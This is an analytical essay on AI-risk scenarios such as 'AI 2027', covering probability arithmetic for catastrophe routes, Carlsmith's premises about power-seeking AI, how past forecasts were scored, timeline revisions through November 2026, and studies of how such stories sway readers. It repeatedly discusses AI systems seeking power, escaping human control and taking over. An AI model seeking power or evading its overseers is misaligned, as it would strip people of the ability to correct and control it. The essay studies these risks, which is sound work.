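1 − 0.97⁸ ≈ 0.22,

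or about 22 percent. Someone could dismiss all eight stories as long shots, be right to do so each time, and still face a greater than one-in-five chance of the outcome. Showing that *AI 2027* is unlikely to come true in detail therefore says little about how likely people are to lose control of AI. Much of its detail could change without affecting the ending. If the safety team's memo had reached a different newspaper a month later, the exact story would be false, but the committee would face the same choice.

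Tversky and Kahneman warned that judging probabilities by imagining scenarios leads people to overrate an outcome that requires a series of likely steps, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. For example, people can overrate a plan's chance of success because it is easy to imagine the plan succeeding as a single story, but harder to imagine all the ways it could fail.

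The 22 percent figure depends heavily on the routes being independent. In the table, each route's chance stays at 3 percent and only the relationship between the routes changes.

| Relationship between the eight routes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| Only one of them can happen | 24% |
| They are independent | 22% |
| All need an international AI race, which has a 10% chance; each then has a separate 30% chance | 9% |
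| They all happen together or not at all | 3% |

Real routes to catastrophe probably share causes, such as the fear of losing a race. If so, treating the routes as independent would exaggerate the total danger. Governments could also act on a shared cause. In the third row, preventing the race would remove all eight routes at once.

The list of routes can also mislead by making the total risk look too high. Someone who writes down eight routes is doing much the same exercise as Tetlock's experts, and may give each one 3 percent because a number that small seems harmless. If the correct figure were 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one would be only about 4 percent. Many unlikely routes can add up, but whether they do depends on how likely each one is.

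### Is it fair to multiply the steps?

The best-known attempt to estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probabilities of successive steps is the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, first released in 2021. It covers AI systems that can plan, understand the world well enough to see how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at important tasks. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones were true.

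| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Building ones that don't seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
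| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises gives about 5 percent. In 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. The premises specify no company, month or method of attack, so they are much broader than the steps in a scenario, and thousands of different stories would satisfy them.

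This approach lets critics say exactly where they disagree. Someone who accepts every estimate except the third, and puts that one at 80 percent, gets a total of about 10 percent. A single estimate for "AI catastrophe" would hide the reason for the difference. Separating the premises also makes readers less likely to overlook a weak step because the story is vivid.

Yudkowsky thinks this kind of calculation tends to produce numbers that are too low, and calls the error the multiple-stage fallacy. People rarely give any step a probability close to 100 percent, even when one is justified, so every extra step lowers the total. They also don't properly imagine what the world would be like if the earlier steps had happened, and they leave out other ways of reaching the same result.

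His example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages and gave him a 50 percent chance of surviving each, or about a 2 percent chance of winning the nomination. Trump won it. A candidate who survives three stages is probably stronger than the forecaster thought, so his chance of surviving the fourth should be well above 50 percent. Silver's reasoning would have been flawed even if Trump had lost, and the failed forecast alone proves little, since events with a 2 percent chance sometimes happen.

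The same problem could affect Carlsmith's later premises. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, that would suggest they were capable and hard to control, which would make the next premise more likely. Such a disaster might also frighten governments into acting, which would make that premise less likely. Carlsmith's figures are supposed to include both effects, but readers can't check whether they do.

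Small errors in the premises' probabilities compound, so an author who is slightly too cautious at every step will end up with an overall estimate that is far too low. Raising the probability of each of the first five premises by 10 percentage points brings the overall estimate to 12 percent, and lowering each by 10 points brings it to just under 2 percent.

Yudkowsky criticizes how people choose the numbers. Multiplying them is correct if each probability takes the earlier steps into account. Using his criticism to justify any high estimate would also be a mistake, because the same method can make survival look unlikely. For example, survival might require companies to solve alignment, governments to agree on rules, spies to fail to steal the models, and nobody to cheat. Four steps at 70 percent each would give survival a 24 percent chance. Whichever outcome is divided into steps tends to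 look improbable, so a careful forecaster could estimate both catastrophe and its absence this way and check whether the two add up to 100 percent. If they don't, at least some of the steps need rechecking.

### Why *AI 2027* chose 2027

A story also needs a date. The most likely year (the mode) is often different from the year by which a forecaster thinks the event has a 50% chance of having happened (the median). Suppose a forecaster gives the following invented probabilities for the year of an intelligence explosion.

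| Year | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 15% | 20% |
| 2027 | 22% | 42% |
| 2028 | 16% | 58% |
| 2029 | 10% | 68% |
| 2030 | 7% | 75% |
| Later or never | 25% | 100% |

The mode is 2027, the most likely single year, though it has only a 22 percent chance of being right. The median is 2028, the year in which the running total passes 50 percent. In forecasts of new technology, the median often falls later than the mode because delays can last for decades but the event can't happen before today.

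Kokotajlo was in a similar position when his team published *AI 2027*. Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion was by then 2028, but the team kept 2027 because it was still his mode and "because it would be annoying to change". The other team members' medians were in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that there was perhaps a one-in-five chance of things going at least this fast.

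Choosing the most likely year makes sense for a story, which has to happen at a particular time. But many readers will take the year in the title as a forecast that superintelligence will arrive by then. A government deciding how soon it needs a law should look at the running total of the probabilities instead. With the invented figures, a law that took effect at the start of 2027 would have a 20 percent chance of being too late, and one that took effect at the start of 2028 would have a 42 percent chance. The forecast has changed again since publication, but the title still gives the original year.

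### Asking for surprises

Many planners ask whether a future is plausible rather than how probable it is. *From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* distinguishes the two. A future is plausible in this sense if people can picture it, tell it as a story and accept it as something to act on, whatever its probability.

Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, doubt that people keep the two ideas apart. Both words make people compare a future with what they already know, whereas surprises come from what they don't know. Adding an "other" category to a list of risks allows for missing risks but doesn't help anyone think of them. Derbyshire and colleagues therefore propose that scenario planners, who usually ask for the two most extreme outcomes that are still plausible, could ask for surprising ones instead.

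They tested this on 264 people with university degrees. The participants saw diagrams of the causes behind Covid-19 deaths in England and house prices in the United Kingdom, along with the current figures. They then gave a high and a low value for a date in 2022. Depending on the group, these had to be "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

For house prices, the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £193,000 in the "surprising" group, £91,000 in the "plausible" group and £76,000 in the "probable" group. "Surprising" also produced the widest range overall for Covid-19 deaths, while "plausible" and "probable" did not clearly differ. Adding detail to the explanation had less effect than changing this one word in the question. Participants who saw a more complicated diagram, with more causes and more links between them, did not give a significantly wider range.

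The Covid-19 result is less convincing than the house-price result because the answers varied enormously. Among people who saw the complicated diagram, the "surprising" range was slightly narrower than the "plausible" one. The participants were not specialists, and the experiment measured how far apart their answers were, not whether those answers prepared anyone for what happened. A range that included every possible outcome would never be wrong, but a hospital couldn't use it to decide how many beds to buy.

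An AI scenario can still be useful in this way without being probable, as the lie detector in one of Kokotajlo's games was. But a ministry deciding whether to spend money preparing for such a device would need an estimate of how likely it was. Derbyshire and colleagues accept this and recommend using their method alongside ordinary risk analysis.

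## How have earlier AI scenarios compared with events?

A scenario is harder to score than a forecast because it mixes numbers, such as a company's revenue, with plot, such as a president's decision, and some of its sentences are too vague to be clearly right or wrong. Two scenarios by Daniel Kokotajlo, one from 2021 and one written with colleagues in 2025, are now old enough to compare with events.

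### How to score a story

Anyone scoring a scenario first has to break the story into separate claims with dates. Spicer (2025), in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, did this for Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario. The claim that "the hype is building" in 2022 is hard to test, while the claim about the amount of computation in the largest training run of 2024 is much easier. Numbers and plot also need separate scores, because an author can be right about the speed of a technology and wrong about its politics.

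Spicer borrowed a scoring rule from an earlier report on futurists. Each claim gets 0, 1 or 2 points for correctness and 1 to 5 for difficulty, where 1 means people generally knew it already and 5 means there was no trend to go on. The two numbers are multiplied, which rewards boldness. A nearly correct claim with no trend behind it scores 1 × 5 = 5, more than the 2 × 1 = 2 for a correct claim that people generally knew already.

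The rule for grading a prediction is best set before looking at the results. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay that predicted artificial general intelligence by 2027. It lists in advance the evidence that would change each verdict, which makes it harder to reinterpret a claim later.

A forecast's accuracy should be compared with that of simpler forecasts. An author deserves little credit for a number that anyone could have found by extending a past trend, and even a forecast of no change can be hard to beat. *AI 2027* predicted that AI would reach 85 percent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in software, up from 72 percent. The best actual score was 74.5 percent, according to AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). The scenario was therefore off by 10.5 points, while a forecast of no improvement would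 have been off by 2.5.

In 2021 Kokotajlo proposed a different comparison, asking anyone who criticised his scenario with hindsight to produce one of their own from the same year that was as detailed and more accurate. That's a fair challenge to other scenario writers, but a poor scenario would pass if nobody else had written one.

### *What 2026 Looks Like*

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Spicer found 35 claims in it about 2022 to 2024 and judged 19 completely right, 9 partly right or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. None of the 7 were easy predictions. The share that was completely right fell from 7 of 9 for 2022 to 5 of 10 for 2023 and 7 of 16 for 2024.

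This is an impressive result for a story whose author expected reality to diverge from it quickly, but the scoring was informal. Spicer spent about an hour on it, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several scores after showing them to Eli Lifland, who was about to publish *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo. Scorers can also disagree about whether a prediction came true. Spicer counted the claim that 2024 would bring no substantially bigger models among the most impressive predictions. But in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, an interview about Kokotajlo's record, Collier (2026) told Kokotajlo that companies had trained some bigger models that year, and Kokotajlo agreed.

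| What the story describes | Year in the story | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The United States and China fight over chips with export controls | 2024 | The United States restricted exports in late 2022 |
| New factories ease the chip shortage | 2024 | The factories were late and the shortage got worse |
| AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as experts | 2025 | An AI called Cicero did so in 2022, against people who didn't know it was an AI |
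| Developers improve AI by letting it run longer before it answers | 2025 | Largely right |
| AI propaganda helps to split the internet into separate political territories | 2024 to 2026 | Kokotajlo thinks he was probably wrong |
| AI assistants become useful for serious work | 2026 | Right |
| Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots regularly | 2026 | Too low, since Kokotajlo puts the number in the billions |

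Kokotajlo told Collier that he got some predictions right by extending the trends in Ajeya Cotra's work on how fast models were growing. For others, he had to think through what developers would do once they had a model that could predict text. He worked out the order of the next steps, from chatbots to models that write notes to themselves and then to groups of agents that check each other's work. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

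The largest error was about society. In the story, companies and political movements use AI to censor and persuade, until the left and right live on separate parts of the internet, each with its own software. Kokotajlo suspects his mistake was assuming that technology companies would keep taking sides in politics. He remains unsure how much AI propaganda there is, because the people who run it don't publish their results. Spicer also had the impression that the technical claims were more accurate than those about society.

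The story stops just before its most important events. Kokotajlo later explained in a note that he had an unfinished draft for 2027 in which AI takes over, although his median estimate for advanced AI was then around 2029. The good record up to 2026 therefore covers only the period in which AI becomes useful and popular, before people lose control of it. When Collier asked how far the record should make her trust *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario extends fewer years into the future but contains more technological change, including an intelligence explosion.

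### Was 2025 on schedule?

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025. The project gave each numerical prediction a "pace of progress". For example, if a score was predicted to rise by 20 points in a year and rose by 13, progress was 65 percent as fast as predicted.

The group's overall result was about 65 percent, which it calculated by grouping the predictions into categories, such as computing power and revenue, and then averaging the categories. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gave 75 percent, and taking their median gave 84 percent. The group preferred the lowest figure because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, which it considers a less central sign of progress. That is reasonable, but the 19-point range shows how much a scorer can change the result by choosing an average after seeing the data.

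In *AI 2027*, coding is fully automated around the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence arrives by the end of that year, at 33 months. At 65 percent of that pace, the two events would come about 32 and 51 months after publication, in late 2027 and mid-2029. The group then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, and moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

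OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, four months later than in the scenario. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of other forecasters. Like *AI 2027*, they overestimated scores on the coding benchmark SWE-bench, predicting 88 percent by the end of the year when the real figure was 81. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn, so *AI 2027* was more accurate than they were on revenue but no more accurate on coding.

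One grade depended on which of the group's forecasts was used, because the graph it had published with the story contained a mistake. The forecasts concerned METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. For coding tasks at 80 percent reliability, progress was 1.04 times the pace predicted by a central run of the group's 2025 model, but only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph.

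The lowest grade, 17 percent, was for uplift, the amount by which AI speeds up research on AI software. In a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, a team member explained that the grade was low mostly because the team had revised its estimate of the starting point. The team wrote the story before METR published its trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI than without it. The team's estimate for late 2025 was close to its original estimate for early 2025, so the low grade reflects how poorly anyone could measure uplift more than how fast uplift was growing.

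In a note added in July 2026, the group put the overall pace nearer 75 percent, and by August it was giving a range of 70 to 90 percent.

### The criticism of the timing model

The computational physicist titotal had already criticised the model behind the story's dates in June 2025. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* examined the part that estimated when AI would become a "superhuman coder". Titotal had planned to wait for the predictions to fail, but checked the code when the scenario kept spreading.

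The main complaint concerned one of the curves for METR's time horizon. The model started with a horizon of 15 minutes that doubled in 4.5 months, and each later doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before. The total time for an endless series of doublings is then

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The curve reaches infinity after 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. Even an AI that could manage only a nanosecond of work would reach any level of skill by then. A Reddit user tested the full simulation with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds. The simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

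titotal acknowledged that a curve like this can be an acceptable approximation over a short period, and each forecaster gave it only about 40 percent of the weight. But the 10 percent figure greatly influenced the result, and it was entered in the model as exactly known. titotal also found the reasons for choosing this curve weak. One was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them. If so, earlier release dates made recent progress look faster than it was, which is a reason to expect a slower trend.

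Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication and agreed to remove that argument. A newer version of the model also allowed for uncertainty about the 10 percent. But he disagreed about method and defended publishing the model as the least bad one available, since publishing it lets critics see where the estimates come from. In *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought titotal in several places demanded too close a fit to past data.

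titotal was right about an important weakness. In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, listed "huge weaknesses" in predicting automated coding from time horizons. Nobody knows what horizon corresponds to a fully automated programmer, or whether any finite one does, and experts disagree strongly about how far the doublings will speed up. Fast progress since then doesn't rescue the 2025 model, because a forecaster can get a date roughly right with a bad method.

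### Later dates, then earlier ones

The AI Futures Project replaced its model on 31 December 2025. The Japanese trade press article *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026) gave the new model's central dates as May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence. Many people read this as a delay of about four years. Kokotajlo wrote that things seemed to be going somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), which follows a report in The Guardian. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert quoted in the same article, thought people were beginning to appreciate the "enormous inertia" of the real world.

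The team did move its forecast later, but comparing 2027 with a new median exaggerates the delay because the team's earlier medians were already later than 2027. The AI Futures Project published a clarification of this in January.

The dates soon began to move back.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
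| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

An automated coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers. The standard for a superhuman AI researcher is higher, because the company would have to prefer relying on it alone to employing the world's best human researchers without AI. All the forecasts from August onwards assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

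AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) attributes the April change mainly to METR's measurements. The forecasters now thought that the time horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months instead of every 5.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, that he cut his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one. This second reason is a judgement about a single product, which shows how much the forecast still depended on impressions.

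By August the team had a second method, which avoids time horizons and starts from how much AI speeds up a programmer. A speedup of 1 means no help, so the method tracks the excess above 1. Kokotajlo thought that programmers at AI companies were working twice as fast with AI, that the excess was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. Growing from an excess of 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. A third method used revenue. The full versions of all three methods gave similar dates, which the team found somewhat encouraging. The team was still very uncertain, and Lifland's 80 percent range ran from June 2027 to October 2070.

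### Behind the story and ahead of it

On 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report on Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) announced that AI was speeding up AI progress more than it does at the same point in *AI 2027*. Lifland and his colleagues used METR's estimates of the doubling and of AI's share in it to calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, a level the story reaches five months later. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given this less than a 4 percent chance.

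The same group had said in August that AI was progressing at only 70 to 90 percent of the story's pace. That figure compares AI's progress since April 2025, across revenue, computing power, test scores and other measures, with what the story predicted. The November figure comes from one company and covers only how much AI is speeding up research now. Both can be true, because AI can be advancing faster than the story predicted now and still be behind overall after a slower start.

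The 1.7 also measures something different from the uplift that the group graded in February. The February grade concerned software research, whereas the November figure covers overall progress, which also depends on computing power. If software and computing power each contributed half of all progress, doubling the speed of software research alone would make overall progress only 1.5 times as fast. An overall speedup of 1.7 therefore requires a larger speedup in software research.

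The team used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures for the share of research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend what employees say about their own productivity | Mid-2028 |
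| Keep only those runs of the full model that match METR's 1.7 | February 2027 |

These estimates agree fairly well, but they are not independent, because each relies on METR's estimate, Anthropic's own ratings or its employees' impressions. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speedup of only 1.3, and with that speedup the five-month lead could disappear. The earliest date comes from a model that had given the present situation a very low probability, and the team could not establish why the model had been wrong. They published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the post might contain errors, though probably none that would undermine its main conclusions.

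Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He worried that some people were now treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He also thought many of them should have changed their forecasts months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration. The table of dates gives this some support, since a forecaster who revises in the same direction three times in a year may be reacting too little each time, although three revisions are not much evidence. Paul Christiano went further than the AI Futures Project and said AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

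### Sixteen minutes

In *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that these forecasts describe benchmarks and badly overestimate what AI can do in real work. He relies on new internal data from OpenAI and Google. OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates on research tasks of different lengths, and Google released a similar chart for a single period.

At 80 percent reliability, AI could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks and failed tools. Estimates based on test scores were 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google, and the curve published with *AI 2027* was more than 100 times too high. METR had expected some difference, perhaps as much as tenfold, because its human testers were less familiar with the tasks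 than experts doing their own jobs.

If the gap stayed at a factor of 100, real task lengths would trail the forecast by only about 27 months, which is just under seven doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real task length rose far more slowly between June and October than in the scenario or on METR's trend. On that evidence, the forecasts are wrong about the speed of improvement as well as the starting point.

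His comparison has two difficulties. First, *AI 2027* plotted its curve on METR's scale and warned that real work might be different, so the 100-fold gap doesn't prove that the original prediction was wrong by that measure. The gap does show that success on METR's scale is weak evidence that AI can replace a researcher. Second, employees decide which tasks to give to AI. If they hand over messier work as AI improves, the success rate could stay flat while AI becomes more useful.

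Naam and the AI Futures Project are also measuring different things. An AI that often fails at a 20-minute task can still speed up a company if people check its work and restart it, and METR found that AI at Anthropic was helping mainly in this way. But a superhuman AI researcher has to work without people. Naam's data suggest this is far off, whereas the AI Futures Project expects AI to improve quickly because it already contributes so much to its own development.

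They also disagree about what caused Anthropic's acceleration. Naam thinks much of it was Anthropic catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, though their analysis does not settle how much AI contributed. OpenAI's own research also supports Naam's view, since it found only a slight speedup at OpenAI. Naam can't examine the strongest evidence against his view because Anthropic had METR redact it.

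It should be clear by the end of 2027 whether the AI Futures Project's new forecast was right, provided people can agree on whether anyone deliberately slowed development. Anthropic's postponed training run would not excuse a wrong forecast, since Lifland himself thinks the postponement makes a difference of only days.

### The plot so far

These numbers don't show whether *AI 2027* is right about secrecy, governments and oversight. A company's research could speed up as it does in the story while its leaders, competitors and regulators behaved differently. Most of the political plot takes place in 2027, so it is too early to judge the theft of OpenBrain's model, the White House's growing role or the committee's vote, though some differences between the story and events are already visible.

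| | In *AI 2027* | By the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead over American competitors | Three to nine months | Zero to two months, in the authors' February grading |
| Best models | OpenBrain stops releasing them in January 2027 | Companies still release new models, after a delay |
| Outside evaluators | One week with a weaker model, in July 2027 | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, with much of the evidence redacted |
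| Regulation | Nothing meaningful | EU enforcement, several state laws and a voluntary White House accord |
| Who asks for limits | Competitors, once they have fallen behind | The heads of leading companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI |
| How the public learns of the danger | A memo leaked in October 2027 | An attack on another company in July 2026 |

The smaller lead matters most for the rest of the plot, in which OpenBrain can keep its progress secret and still stay ahead because nobody else is close. A company whose competitors are a month or two behind has less time to be careful, as the race model predicts, but is also much less likely to be the only one with dangerous AI. One reader of the February grading pointed out that customers now seemed to get the best coding agents about a month after the developers did. The reader also complained that the grading didn't identify the leading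 company, which people would need to know to check the claim.

The story and reality differ more on the call for limits, because in reality the leading companies themselves asked for a slower pace and the President refused. The real and fictional presidents both reason from a fear of losing to China. The story deserves little credit for predicting this, because officials were already describing AI as a race with China when it appeared.

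The 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has a similar weakness. On the scorecard, three of its eight main predictions were on track and only one, that openly available models would fade, was clearly wrong. But the essay's argument about international politics is weaker if anyone can download a capable model, so counting that error as one miss in eight would understate its importance. A scorer also has to consider how much of the rest of the story depends on each claim.

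## Do such stories change minds and decisions?

A scenario can influence people even if it is inaccurate. Popularity doesn't guarantee influence, since readers may enjoy a story without believing it, or believe it without changing what they do. Experiments show fairly clearly that reading about the dangers of AI makes people more worried, at least for an hour or so. It is much harder to show that a story changed what a government did, even for the most famous American film about nuclear war.

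### One victim or many

Researchers gave 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia a short story about one of four risks from AI: biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. Each story had two versions, one about a single victim and one that used statistics to describe the scale of the problem. Concern about AI rose whichever story people read, but significantly more when the story was about a single victim.

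Participants also found the stories with a victim more vivid, which statistically accounted for the difference in concern. The most effective story, about a victim of an AI-designed nerve agent, was the only one set in a hypothetical future, while the others came from news reports. An invented event can therefore worry people at least as much as a real one, though nerve agents may simply be more frightening than deepfakes.

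Older research on charity found that people give more to help one identified person than to help a large number, and that their sympathy may begin to fade as soon as there is a second victim. Stories about human extinction have trouble using this effect, because an AI catastrophe would have billions of victims, none of whom has been harmed yet. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, nearly everybody dies, but the plot follows a company and a committee, so readers have no particular person to grieve for.

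Warnings can raise concern even when they have no victim or plot. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, had 97 Americans read extracts from three published articles about catastrophic and other large-scale harms from AI. One extract included a warning that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. The participants answered questions before and after reading, including one about whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Reading the extracts substantially changed their views.

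Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI. Some explanations used human terms, such as "thinks", and others avoided them. The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions, so the content of a warning probably matters more than whether it describes AI as a person. But Hou and colleagues included the alarming articles only to check that a single reading could change anyone's answers. They did not test whether a story works better than an argument.

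A message's effect also depends on the emotion it appeals to. In an experiment with 1,200 Americans, a fearful message about AI raised people's estimates of the risk the most, while a hopeful one increased support for regulation more, partly because it persuaded readers that regulation could work. Fear had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. An author who wants to build support for regulation may therefore need a believable good ending as well as a frightening one. That is difficult for authors who, like Lifland's team, can't find a realistic route to a good ending.

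Giving a date in the near future seems to affect readers less than one might expect. In a March 2024 survey, Americans were randomly assigned to read that experts expected AI capable of replacing many kinds of workers in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to read no date. Even those who read that it could happen soon did not worry much about losing their jobs, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, and the political scientist Anil Menon called their beliefs "stubborn". This suggests that putting 2027 in a title won't persuade readers by itself, but the survey used short summaries of expert opinion, so a full story with a date could still do more.

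### Newcomers change their minds most

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. He then discussed objections with the physicist Greg Kestin for about 35 minutes and took questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 audience members gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

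| Earlier familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 percentage points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The remaining person had heard nothing about the subject before. Across the whole group, the median answer rose from the 40–60 percent range to the 60–80 percent range, but 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times, and the average rose by only about six points. Because people chose from seven ranges, a few changed answers could move the median a long way.

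This audience was unusual. About 180 people chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and those who answered both surveys started with a median estimate of 50 percent, compared with the 5 percent that AI researchers gave in a 2023 survey. The surveys had no comparison group, and people may have felt pressure to agree with a speaker they had just heard, even though they answered anonymously. They also had to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", so their answers estimate the danger without outside oversight. Someone who expected governments to step in could have given a lower number for the overall danger.

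The difference between newcomers and experts is still informative because both groups attended the same event under the same conditions. People who already know the arguments have less to learn from hearing them again. If scenarios work similarly, they will have more influence on a legislator who has never thought about superintelligence than on an AI researcher who rejected the idea years ago.

### Absorption and closeness

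Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation". An absorbed reader pictures the events and wants to know what happens next, which leaves less attention for objections. A story also gives sceptics less to argue with. *AI 2027* has a committee vote to keep using a dangerous model because its members fear China, without having to defend the general claim that committees make bad decisions under pressure. To dispute that claim, a reader has to stop following the plot and work out what the claim is.

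Stories can also make a distant risk feel personal to the reader. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI program that helps people write about their own lives after some event. It prompts the person for details about themselves, writes a plausible opening and plans how the event might affect them. The person then continues the story, and the program suggests a few words whenever they pause.

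One experiment, with 1,007 Americans, was about cuts to science funding. Some participants spent about six minutes using the program to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of the cuts. Others read an existing story about a girl cured of cancer by a new therapy. A third group used the program to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. A second experiment, with 894 people, was about a cyberattack on satellites. There, the reading group got a scenario from a NATO workshop about how such an attack would affect daily life.

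The table shows, in standard deviations, how much higher people scored after writing a relevant story. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.5 means the average person in the higher-scoring group scored above about 69 percent of the other group.

| Topic | Comparison group | How close the risk felt | Support for policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science funding | Read a story | +0.36 | +0.16 |
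| Science funding | Wrote about something irrelevant | +0.80 | +0.10, not statistically significant |
| Satellite attack | Read a scenario | +0.38 | +0.54 |
| Satellite attack | Wrote about something irrelevant | +0.90 | +0.67 |

These figures also give a rough estimate of the effect of ordinary reading. Compared with irrelevant writing, reading the satellite scenario made the risk feel about 0.5 standard deviations closer (0.90 − 0.38), but it raised support for policy by only about 0.13 (0.67 − 0.54). For science funding, reading made the issue feel about 0.4 closer and did not raise support. Published AI scenarios are much more like these fixed texts than like a story people write about themselves, so they may make the danger feel closer without much increasing readers' support for any particular law.

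Writing about a satellite attack influenced policy views far more than writing about science funding did. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected this because satellite security divides Americans less. But they also changed how they measured support, from two questions in the first experiment to seven sliders in the second, partly so that people who already supported the policy had room to show an increase. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from politics. Like satellite security, AI regulation may once have divided Americans less, but by late 2026 the president and the heads of the leading companies had taken public positions on it.

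People new to the topic changed their minds more here too. Among those who knew little about science funding, writing raised support by 0.32 standard deviations more than reading did, but the difference was almost zero among the better informed.

When Ashkinaze and colleagues combined the experiments, a feeling of closeness to the issue accounted for most of the change in attitudes that they could explain. Absorption in the story added little unless people also felt closer to the issue. The researchers did not assign closeness or absorption at random, so something else could have influenced both people's feelings and their opinions. Still, the result suggests that a gripping story about a secret laboratory may do little to change readers' attitudes if they see no connection to their own lives.

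Writing may also be more persuasive than reading because people produce some of the reasons themselves. Kokotajlo has run workshops in which people write out how they expect AI to develop. In a podcast interview, *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), he recalled that several participants moved their forecasts for superintelligence earlier. They had described rapid progress for the next few years, followed by a gap of perhaps 15 years that they could no longer explain. They may have found a real inconsistency in their views, but spending two hours imagining superintelligence may also have led them to expect it, just as Carroll's students came to expect the 1976 election result they had imagined.

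### After the reading ends

Hou and colleagues questioned people immediately after they had read the articles, in sessions that averaged 38 minutes, and Kestin and Soares questioned people at the end of the event. Neither result shows what people thought a month later, which matters because a short-lived opinion is of little use to someone who wants a law passed.

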